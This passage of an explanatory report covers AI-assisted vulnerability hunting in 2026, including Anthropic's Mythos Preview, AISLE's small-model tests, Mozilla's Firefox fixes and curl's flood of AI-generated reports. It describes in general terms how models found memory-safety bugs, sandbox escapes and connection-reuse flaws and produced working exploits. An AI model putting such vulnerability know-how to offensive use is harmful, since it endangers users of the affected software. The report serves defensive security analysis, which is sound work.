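A larger sample makes that estimate look too high. Anthropic (2026) has since published severity ratings for 1,868 findings by its Claude models, and the outside firms gave exactly the same rating in 88% of cases. But they agreed on only 170 (56%) of the 302 findings that the models rated critical, the most serious category. The firms also raised 19 other findings to critical, for a total of 189.

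The same firms judged that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by 2 November 2026 were real. The firms work for Anthropic, and the figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix, so it is not a confirmation rate.

### Small models and the same bugs

Within two days of the announcement, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this ability was already widely available. His company, AISLE, gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function, explained where its data came from, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the overflow. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

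The models' results differed more on the OpenBSD bug. GPT-OSS-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, worked out the whole chain of mistakes in one answer and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had made. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

After the article came out, a reader named Chase Brower gave the smallest model the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran both versions three times on several models. These are the results for the six that completed every run, with AISLE's own grades for the OpenBSD test:

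| Model | Found the FreeBSD bug | Recognised the fixed code as safe | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B- |

This weakens the original result considerably. Three of the six models reported a flaw every time, whether or not there was one, so their success on the faulty version doesn't show that they could tell the difference. In most of the false positives, the model claimed that an attacker could supply a negative length, which is impossible because FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned number. Fort accepted the test as fair and took it as support for his main argument, that the system around the model matters more than the model because the system has to catch such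 errors.

A more basic objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part of the models' search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE told the models which code to look at and what sort of bug to look for. Mythos Preview had started with an entire operating system. Fort had already conceded that his prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider wraparound, and that the results were an upper limit on what the models would do in an autonomous search. He replied that any good scaffold narrows down the code before a model examines it closely. That is true, but a scaffold has to examine thousands of harmless functions to reach the faulty one, and a model that flags most of them as vulnerable is of little use.

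AISLE tried to answer the objection in *System Over Model* by running a simple scanner, nano-analyzer, over a whole codebase without being given the bugs' locations. The scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD bug, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model, and led to the discovery of new FreeBSD bugs that maintainers confirmed. AISLE reported only candidate bugs in OpenBSD. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the first test, at least for simple overflows.

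AISLE also did well on live targets. FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026, and Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, credits three to Carlini and three to AISLE, his company. The equal counts don't show how serious the bugs were or how much each side spent.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model already available to the public, also reproduced the OpenBSD bug. It did so in all three runs when the security company Vidoc repeated the test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) cited AISLE's work and called it unclear how much of an advance the new models were.

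Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells models and AISLE sells a system that can work with any developer's models, but their results are compatible. By April 2026, small models could recognise a simple overflow in a function that someone had selected, and a few could follow the arithmetic behind the OpenBSD bug. Nobody had shown that a small model could find that bug in the full source code with a tolerable rate of false alarms.

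### Epoch AI's review and the open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about exploiting bugs than about finding them. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly test exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

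Epoch AI found no suitable benchmark for bug discovery on which the best models did not already score close to the maximum, so it looked at the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organizations. That number exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the rise could reflect people searching harder. Earlier tools had evidently found a lot too, since Mythos Preview added little to their findings in curl. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in discovery was probably fewer false positives and better judgement of which bugs mattered. This agrees fairly well with the OSS-Fuzz test, where the older models trailed by a factor of two on mild crashes and failed completely at the top tier.

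Open-weight models improved quickly over the following months. Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that they trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder targets, but that a good scaffold closed most of the gap. One open-weight model, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Opus throughout. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that by June two security companies had found its successor, GLM-5.2, on a par with leading American models on benchmarks that included vulnerability discovery. GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as those models.

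GLM-5.3 came out in August. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing with selected partners and then released them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai claims the best result yet for vulnerability discovery on the CyberGym benchmark. The term "vulnerability discovery" is misleading here because, as Epoch AI explains, CyberGym gives a model the description of a known bug and asks for an input that triggers it. A high score shows that the model can understand and reproduce a flaw that someone has pointed out, which is close to what AISLE tested in April. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 would find the OpenBSD bug from the source code alone. Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and the results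 of those scans would be better evidence.

### The findings that Anthropic withheld

When Anthropic made its announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, so outsiders had to take most of the claims on trust. To make some of them checkable later, Carlini and colleagues published 15 cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but anyone who later receives the document can confirm that it produces the same hash and therefore existed when the hash was published. The researchers promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the bug. In July 2026, their post still showed the hashes.

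Several of the withheld bugs have probably become public since. In April, Carlini and colleagues described a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on a shared computer. They said the monitor was written in a memory-safe language and the flaw let a malicious guest write to the host's memory. CVE-2026-5747, in Amazon's Firecracker, fits this description. AWS (2026) thanked Anthropic for the report and said the flaw affected only an optional feature and none of Amazon's own cloud services.

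The April post also mentioned further FreeBSD vulnerabilities. Later that month, FreeBSD fixed two kernel flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control, and credited them to Carlini "using Claude". In *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, the FreeBSD developer cracauer@ wondered whether that meant Mythos Preview or a public model. Another hash covered a way to bypass certificate checks in a cryptography library. This could be either CVE-2026-34580 in Botan or CVE-2026-5194 in wolfSSL. In *Glasswing initial update*, Anthropic promised a full analysis of the wolfSSL flaw.

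These matches rest on resemblance alone. Anthropic now publishes its findings with hashes on a dashboard, but *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies a different hash function (SHA-3-512 instead of April's SHA-3-224) and a different document format. A reader can check a finding against the dashboard's hash, but can't use that hash to confirm that the finding is one of the 15 from April. The dashboard also covers only open-source software, so it would not include the hashed flaws in a phone's lock screen and a closed-source operating system. None of its public CVEs clearly corresponds to the two browser exploits.

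The dashboard was slow to add findings at first. In June, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that it had shown the same 27 fixed findings for almost three weeks, and that ten others were past Anthropic's own 90-day deadline for publication. By 2 November it listed more than 90 public CVEs. By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities.

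## Firefox: hundreds of confirmed bugs in a fuzzed browser

Fixes to Firefox came much faster than fixes for most of the other vulnerabilities Anthropic found. Mozilla, the browser's developer, fixed 22 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year. It then ran the models itself and fixed 271 more in a single release. Mozilla also had its own fuzzing team, so it could compare the bugs the models found with those its older methods had found.

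### Two decades of testing

A browser is hard to secure because it runs code and decodes files from any website its user visits. Mozilla has written parts of Firefox in memory-safe Rust, but cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++ code. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes a long history of extensive fuzzing, static analysis and security review. Until recently, an internal red team, which attacks the browser to find its weaknesses, relied mostly on techniques like fuzzing. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* acknowledges that fuzzing coverage was uneven because some parts of the browser are harder to fuzz than others. Expert researchers read the source code to find bugs that fuzzers couldn't, but this was slow and few people could do it.

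Mozilla also designs Firefox assuming that some bugs will remain. Each website runs in a separate process inside a sandbox, which limits what the process can do. A more privileged "parent" process controls the browser. An attacker who takes over a website's process normally needs a second bug, a sandbox escape, to get past those limits.

Mozilla shipped about 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). It had asked earlier models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to look for vulnerabilities by reading high-risk code. The results showed some promise, but there were too many false positives to do this on a large scale.

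### The 112 reports from Opus 4.6

Anthropic's models had nearly solved CyberGym, a benchmark in which models write inputs that trigger known bugs, so the company needed a harder test. It chose Firefox because the browser was so well tested (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Opus 4.6 could reproduce a high percentage of Firefox's old CVEs, but it might have seen some of them in training, so the researchers asked it to find new bugs in the current version.

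Anthropic's team started with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which they could analyse separately from the rest of the browser. After 20 minutes, the model reported a use-after-free. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the bug, and the team sent it to Mozilla with a patch that the model had written. By then the model had found 50 more unique inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, without validating each one or being sure that it affected security.

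In two weeks, the researchers scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports. Mozilla assigned CVEs to 22 of the bugs. According to The Hacker News (2026), 14 were high severity, seven moderate and one low. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports were true positives. The bugs were all real, but 90 were ordinary bugs, so only about 20% of the reports described vulnerabilities. Mozilla had asked for crashes whose importance was uncertain, so it would be unfair to count the 90 as failures. But the 100% true-positive rate doesn't measure how well Opus 4.6 could tell a vulnerability from a harmless crash.

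Some of the less serious findings were failed assertions, which overlapped with what fuzzers usually find. The model also found classes of logic errors that fuzzers had missed. Mozilla gives no number for either group.

Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the bugs. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without the sandbox. Anthropic repeated the experiment with a newer model, Mythos Preview, using the bugs in the JavaScript engine, and got 181 working exploits.

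### Mozilla's own search

After fixing the first reported bugs in February, Mozilla built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. At first, its engineers used Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes, watching the agent work and adjusting its instructions. They then ran many agents in parallel on temporary virtual machines, with each agent searching one file. In the basic prompt, they told the agent that this part of the code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test case.

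Mozilla used human judgement and automated signals to choose where to look, whereas in Anthropic's OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches the model ranked the files itself. Its engineers also built a system to remove duplicates and track each bug through triage, repair and release. When Mozilla got early access to Mythos Preview, it could simply swap in the new model.

### What the 271 counts

Mozilla said that Firefox 150, released on 21 April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that the official advisory credited Claude with only three CVEs. Those three, one rated high and two moderate, were for bugs that Anthropic's researchers had reported separately and are not among the 271.

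The 271 are inside three other CVEs, in which Mozilla grouped the bugs that its own staff had found. The advisory, Mozilla (2026), also lists the older supported versions that each group affects:

| CVE | Bugs | Oldest version listed as affected |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 | 149 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 | 115 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 | 140 |

These add up to 316 because Mozilla's staff also found bugs by fuzzing, by manual inspection and by running the scaffold with other models.

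The versions roughly indicate the bugs' ages. Version 115 dates from 2023 and version 140 from June 2025, so 55 of the bugs had survived almost three years of testing, and another 107 had survived at least ten months. The remaining 154 may be in newer code, or Mozilla may not have carried their fixes back to older versions, so it is unclear how many of the 271 had survived years of fuzzing.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the bug, not that anyone has shown how to exploit it. Mozilla gives this rating to errors such as use-after-frees that AddressSanitizer detects, and assumes that an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort. Assuming this rather than proving it leaves more time to find and fix other bugs. Because of the sandbox, exploiting one of the 180 bugs would not necessarily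 be enough to take over a computer.

### What the fuzzers had missed

Mozilla hasn't said how many of the 271 bugs a fuzzer could have found, but it has broken down the 423 security bugs it fixed across all its releases in April. Outside researchers reported 41, and the 271 came from Mythos Preview. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, and says roughly a third of those also came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models, and a third from other techniques such as fuzzing. Mozilla's scaffold therefore found about 345 of the bugs, and its older techniques found about 37. These counts don't measure what fuzzers could have found with better harnesses or more time.

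Mozilla also published 12 of its bug reports, a selection it calls somewhat arbitrary. One concerns the `rowspan` attribute, which sets how many rows a cell covers in an HTML table. Firefox limits ordinary values, but a value of 0 extends the cell to the end of its table section, however long that is. If there are more than 65,535 rows, the count no longer fits in its 16-bit field. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years, probably for the same reason they missed slice 65,535 in FFmpeg: each extra row runs the same code as the one before.

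Another bug was 20 years old and involved XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Firefox stored some data in a table and kept a pointer to one entry during a lookup. If the document triggered a second lookup during the first, Firefox could move the table to a larger block of memory and free the old one. The first lookup would then continue with a pointer to freed memory. To find this bug, a fuzzer has to nest the lookups and make the table grow at the right moment.

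Five of the 12 bugs let an attacker escape a sandbox. Most of these require the attacker to already control a website's process, which can then send the parent process messages that a normal Firefox would never send. A fuzzer that only generates web pages can't produce such messages. Mozilla had some success with fuzzing techniques it developed for this part of the browser, but found that the models covered it much more thoroughly.

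To simulate the attacker, Mozilla lets an agent change Firefox's source code, but only code that runs inside the sandboxed process. This restriction rules out crashes in the parent process that no real attacker could cause.

At least six of the 12 are use-after-frees or out-of-bounds reads. AddressSanitizer detects both, so the fuzzers were already able to detect these bugs but had not produced an input or sequence of events that triggered them.

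### What test cases leave out

Mozilla's Firefox engineers told Anthropic that they trusted its reports because of the minimal test cases, the detailed demonstrations and the proposed patches. A minimal test case contains little besides what triggers the bug. An engineer can run it and see the failure before deciding whether the model's explanation is correct. Mozilla's engineers began landing fixes within hours of Anthropic's first reports.

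Mozilla's own search also relied on test cases. An agent could run its test and drop an idea that didn't work, whereas the earlier models had only read the code. Mozilla hasn't published how many runs it made, what they cost or how many findings its engineers rejected, so readers can't calculate a hit rate or a confirmation rate from the 271 bugs.

Version 150 also fixed seven flaws that could bypass Firefox's protections and one spoofing flaw that could make the browser show something misleading. Outside researchers reported all eight. Such flaws usually don't cause a crash. Mozilla described all 316 bugs in its three groups as memory safety bugs.

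Its agents also found some problems of other kinds. In one of the 12 published reports, a hijacked website process could send the parent process any image as desktop wallpaper, and the parent would decode it. This is dangerous only if the image decoder also has a bug, and finding it required recognizing that the parent shouldn't trust the image. By September, the advisory for Firefox 155, Mozilla (2026), described the groups more broadly as "internally found bugs", with evidence of memory corruption or "another security-relevant defect".

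### Can defenders find all the bugs?

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued in April that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Attackers have long had the advantage because they need only one bug, while defenders have too much code to check. An attacker could spend months of expert work finding a bug that automated tools would miss. If models can find everything that experts can, defenders can find those bugs too, without months of expert work.

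Holley also said that Mozilla had seen no type of bug that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't, and no bug from the model that an elite researcher couldn't have found. He concluded that "the defects are finite" because people design software like Firefox in modules they can understand. These comparisons can cover only bugs that somebody has found.

Earlier work on Firefox's design offers some support for his optimism. Researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze the prototypes in the parent process by default instead of fixing each case separately. In its logs, the agents often tried this route and failed. Defenders can evidently remove some types of bug without finding every example.

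Even if the number of bugs is finite, it may never reach zero, because developers keep adding code. Holley himself warned that AI-written code could make software too complex for people to understand. In May, Mozilla said it planned to have models scan each change as developers made it, which should catch some new bugs before release.

A more serious objection is that finding a bug doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can show attackers where the bug was. Mozilla keeps its bug reports private until most users have updated, but it can't hide the changed code. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla had seen signs that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn a Firefox patch into an attack on older versions. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit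 more in the long run, but accept that attackers might benefit first.

In July, Mozilla fixed two critical Firefox flaws that already had public exploit code, though Mozilla (2026) knew of no attacks using it. Since September, Mozilla has released new versions more often, so fixes reach users sooner.

Neither argument can be tested cleanly on later releases, because Mozilla's advisories rarely show which bugs AI found. The advisory for Firefox 155 lists 25 individual CVEs and four groups of unstated size, and none of the credits mentions AI. By version 158, Mozilla was publishing a separate entry for each bug, but *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) credits internally found bugs only to "Mozilla". It also credits at least six high-severity bugs to Amy Burnett of OpenAI, but doesn't indicate whether she used a model.

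The total number of fixes is more informative:

| Period or release | Security fixes |
|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20–30 |
| April 2026, all releases | 423 |
| Firefox 158, 13 October 2026 | 77 |
| Firefox 159, 27 October 2026 | 167 |

The figure for version 158 comes from eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026). For version 159, Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) counted 108 high-severity, 52 moderate-severity and seven low-severity vulnerabilities. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) probably exaggerates in attributing all 167 to OpenAI's tools, since Mozilla's staff and many outside researchers were also finding bugs.

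October's two main releases together fixed 244 vulnerabilities, roughly ten times the monthly rate of 2025. If Mozilla had nearly exhausted the bugs that models could find, the total should have fallen much closer to the old rate. The total was well below April's, as Holley's argument would predict, but version 159 had more than twice as many fixes as version 158 two weeks earlier. Better models or more effort could explain this increase even if the number of remaining bugs was shrinking.

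In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) confirm that in November Mozilla was still using the most advanced models to find security bugs. They warn that CVE counts alone do not reliably measure security. Mozilla released Firefox 161, the newest version, on 24 November and updated two older supported versions alongside it (Gonzales, 2026, *Firefox 161 Security Update*).

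## curl: few findings at first, then dozens

Unlike Mozilla, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes how many AI-assisted reports his project rejects, which makes curl the best-documented case of a project receiving such reports. A scan with Mythos Preview in May 2026 found only one vulnerability, which was minor. By November, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

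curl transfers data over networks. Many people know it as a command, but it mostly runs inside other programs as a library, libcurl. Stenberg estimates that there are about 30 billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. It has roughly 176,000 lines of C. Its developers have fuzzed it since the mid-2010s, and they also run several static analysers and deal with every warning, as Stenberg explained in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025).

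### Poor reports and the end of the bounty

In April 2019, curl began paying rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The quality of the reports had fallen sharply by then. About 20% of that year's submissions were what he called AI slop, and only about 5% described a real vulnerability.

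Stenberg tried several ways to stop the slop reports, according to LWN, a news site for free software developers. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. He ended the rewards on 31 January 2026, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

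curl was already receiving useful AI-assisted reports alongside the slop. In one week of December 2025, it received six reports. Two were clearly slop, and one described a real problem. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* that researchers had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then waiting for publication.

By April 2026 the slop had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the confirmation rate at 15–16%, at or slightly above its level in 2024. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. Better models and tools probably explain most of the improvement, since developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg informally that they were seeing the same trend. Ending the rewards may also have discouraged some of the worst reporters.

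### Code that other tools had not read

Google's Big Sleep team sent curl its first accurate AI-assisted vulnerability report in August 2025. The following month, security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. curl's developers made about 50 fixes based on this list. The rest were a few false positives and many issues they disagreed with or considered too minor to change. Rogers then sent two more lists, with 47 and 158 items, and Fort of AISLE sent about 20.

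The number surprised Stenberg, because curl's other tools had stopped reporting problems in this code. His main explanation is that a traditional analyser has to build the program first, and any one build includes only part of curl. For example, curl can use one of several encryption libraries and has separate code for different operating systems. The AI tools read the source without building it, so they examined code that hardly any other analyser had covered. Fuzzers have a similar limitation.

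The tools could also compare the code with its comments and with the rules of network protocols. This is how they found a bug in curl's support for TFTP, a simple protocol for transferring files. Once a server has answered, the client should accept further packets only from the same address and port. curl accepted them from anywhere, so another machine could insert its own data into the transfer. The tools also found a memory leak that had been in the code for Kerberos logins for over a decade. If a message had the wrong length, a function returned early without freeing a block of memory.

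By May 2026, scans with AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more CVEs. The number of fixes is modest for curl, whose developers fix hundreds of bugs in every release. Version 8.20.0, which Stenberg (2026) announced in April, had 282.

### The Mythos scan

Stenberg was offered access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never received it. Someone with access used it to scan curl for him on 6 May. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* does not name this person, and Stenberg doesn't know what prompts they used.

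He later published the full report under his username in *curl security review log* (bagder, 2026). The search differed from the one Anthropic ran on OpenBSD and FFmpeg. The scan covered 178,000 lines, of which the model and its subagents read about 64,000 line by line. The model predicted few findings in the most heavily used code, so it prioritized recent changes, obscure protocols and error handling. It then did variant analysis, grouping curl's 188 published CVEs by type of mistake and searching the whole codebase for similar mistakes.

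The file-by-file reading turned up no memory-safety vulnerabilities. The variant analysis and searches that extended it produced five findings that the report labelled "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

Three of the five involved reused connections. Opening a connection takes time, so libcurl keeps old ones and reuses them for later transfers. It must first check that the new transfer has the same identity and security settings as the old one. In 2023, curl's developers fixed a vulnerability by adding a function that compared the two transfers' login keys for SSH connections. But according to the report, both values were always empty when the function compared them, so they always matched. A transfer with one person's key could therefore continue on a connection that belonged to someone else. The report included a test in which the second transfer succeeded with a key that the server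 did not accept.

After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one of the five findings as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. It classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they described real shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned.

Stenberg doesn't say in his account which finding was accepted. It may be CVE-2026-8286, titled "wrong STARTTLS connection reuse", since one of the five findings was about STARTTLS, a command that switches an unencrypted connection to an encrypted one.

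The report also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. It had 35 findings in total, including minor observations (Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] July 3, 2026*), and curl's developers had dealt with all of them by early July.

### Hype, or a target that others had already cleaned

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. He still considers AI analysers much better than traditional ones, and he expects any project using them for the first time to find large numbers of bugs.

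SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that others in the industry instead attributed the result to the good condition of curl's code. Years of audits and several AI scans had already removed the easier bugs. Stenberg partly agrees, since he also says the first tools had more and easier bugs to find.

But many bugs remained. On 24 June, seven weeks after the scan, curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in version 8.21.0, a record for one release. The previous release had come out a week before the scan, so nearly all 18 were probably in the code that the model examined. The maintainers had accepted only one of the model's findings, so other people reported the remaining 17.

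AISLE found six of them. One, in a login mechanism called SASL, was a double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice. Another was a use-after-free in the code for HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol. The Mythos report had marked both areas as clean.

So the scan found little partly because it missed a lot. This supports Stenberg's scepticism about that scan, but it is weaker evidence about the model. Anthropic needed about a thousand runs to get its results on OpenBSD, whereas curl received the results of one scan by an unnamed person. Other AI-assisted searches also had modest results. In early June, an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues, one of which curl accepted as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

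### A flaw from 2001

Stenberg lists four of the 18 vulnerabilities as medium severity and 14 as low. One of the low-severity ones, CVE-2026-8932, had been in curl since version 7.7, released in March 2001. It is the oldest vulnerability ever reported in curl.

Some servers require a client to identify itself with a certificate. Arghire explains in *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* that libcurl could reuse an existing connection even after a program had switched to a different certificate or private key. The server would then treat the new request as coming from the previous identity. The flaw affects programs that use libcurl, but it does not affect the curl command.

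AISLE found this flaw too. The Mythos scan had searched specifically for settings that libcurl fails to compare before it reuses a connection. It found some, but this flaw was not among its five main findings.

Half of curl's vulnerabilities were more than six years old when they were reported, and the average age was over eight years. Stenberg, in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, suggested that a sharp drop in the median age of newly reported bugs would be a sign that old bugs were running out, but that drop had not happened by June.

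### More reports than the maintainers could handle

In mid-April, curl was receiving a report every 20 hours on average (Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*). By late May the rate was four to five times that of 2024. For each report, someone has to check the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the bug first appeared and, if it is a vulnerability, write a public advisory. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg wrote that this work took up almost all his days. He was used to working 50 hours a week, but his wife was worried about his hours for the first time.

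In July, the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month, which they called their "summer of bliss". Stenberg thought it might have been their best decision in a long while. The pause probably explains why the next release had fewer security fixes:

| Version | Release date in 2026 | Security fixes | Total since curl began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 8 | 188 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 | 206 |
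| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 9 | 215 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 24 | 239 |

Stenberg raised his forecast as the number of reports grew. In April he thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by June he expected more than 70. A week before the October release, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 vulnerabilities for it, and Stenberg's *Category Archives* gives the final number as 24.

By far the most serious of those 24 was CVE-2026-92392, a use-after-free that Luna Tong of Anthropic found with the company's new OSS-Scanner service and reported on 15 September. In May, Stenberg had taken comfort that almost nobody was finding terrible vulnerabilities, and that curl had not published a high-severity one since October 2023.

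libcurl keeps a record, called a handle, for each transfer. If a server cut off an HTTP/2 upload in a certain way, libcurl ended the transfer but kept a pointer to its handle. The application then freed the handle, and libcurl followed the old pointer while it was closing down. A malicious server could in principle use this to run its own code on the client's machine.

In *Tag Archives*, Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely because many conditions have to be right, and that a crash is much more likely. Still, curl's security team confirmed the bug within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. This bug is the best evidence from curl against the view that Anthropic's tools were mostly hype. It is less clear how much of the work Tong did, and Stenberg only presumes that the scanner uses Anthropic's models.

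### Forty-five reports in one email

OSS-Scanner regularly scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, much as OSS-Fuzz fuzzes them. A curl maintainer, Max Dymond, applied to join in late October. On 5 November, the curl project received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low, along with 23 ordinary bugs.

The maintainers gave a first verdict on all 45 within days, which Stenberg published on his blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*:

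| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The fix proposed in the completely wrong report would have replaced correct curl code with code that introduced the vulnerability the report described.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described real problems, close to the 94% that Anthropic's outside reviewers found across all projects. The usual share at curl was much lower. About 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year were ordinary bugs, and if the confirmation rate was still about what it had been in April, roughly 60% were either bugs or real vulnerabilities. OSS-Scanner was unusually good at finding bugs but poor at recognising which ones mattered for security. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

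The reports also took a lot of work to handle. Stenberg found them far too long, even when the problem was simple. Many came with a suggested fix, but a maintainer usually had to write a different one. When he published the results, 11 of the bugs still needed attention. Most of the problems were theoretical, in that no user had run into them. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if later scans produced equally trivial findings.

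However, curl had already fixed the scanner's most important find in October, so the November batch alone makes the service look worse than it is.

### Where curl draws the line

The 11% rate is not strictly comparable with the 15–16% from April, because curl had raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities in the meantime. The maintainers now treat more of the unlikely cases as ordinary bugs. With only 45 reports, accepting two more would have raised the rate to 15.6%.

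The distinction between a bug and a vulnerability was not always clear. In April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then changed his mind the same afternoon. In another case, a researcher complained to MITRE that the curl project had refused to assign a CVE. The bug was in how curl checks a website's certificate when the address begins with a dot, as in `.example.com`. The domain name system (DNS) doesn't allow such an address, so an attacker would first have to tamper with the victim's machine or network. The curl project fixed the bug but considered the risk too small for a CVE. MITRE asked the project for its reasons three times and agreed in June that the bug didn't need one.

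Stenberg argues for a high bar for CVEs because each one makes security teams all over the world check and update their software. He says AI models often combine options in ways no real program would, and that the models' users treat each odd result as a vulnerability. But curl can't simply ignore low-severity flaws, because if it refuses to issue a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and get one from someone else.

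A confirmation rate also depends on which reports go into it:

| Source of the reports | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Everyone, spring 2026 | About one every 20 hours | 15–16% |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 (5%) |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |

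The Mythos scan has the highest rate here only because the table leaves out findings that were not labeled confirmed vulnerabilities in its report. The rate falls to 3% if all 35 findings are counted. The 22 issues from Trail of Bits varied in severity and were probably not all meant as vulnerabilities either.

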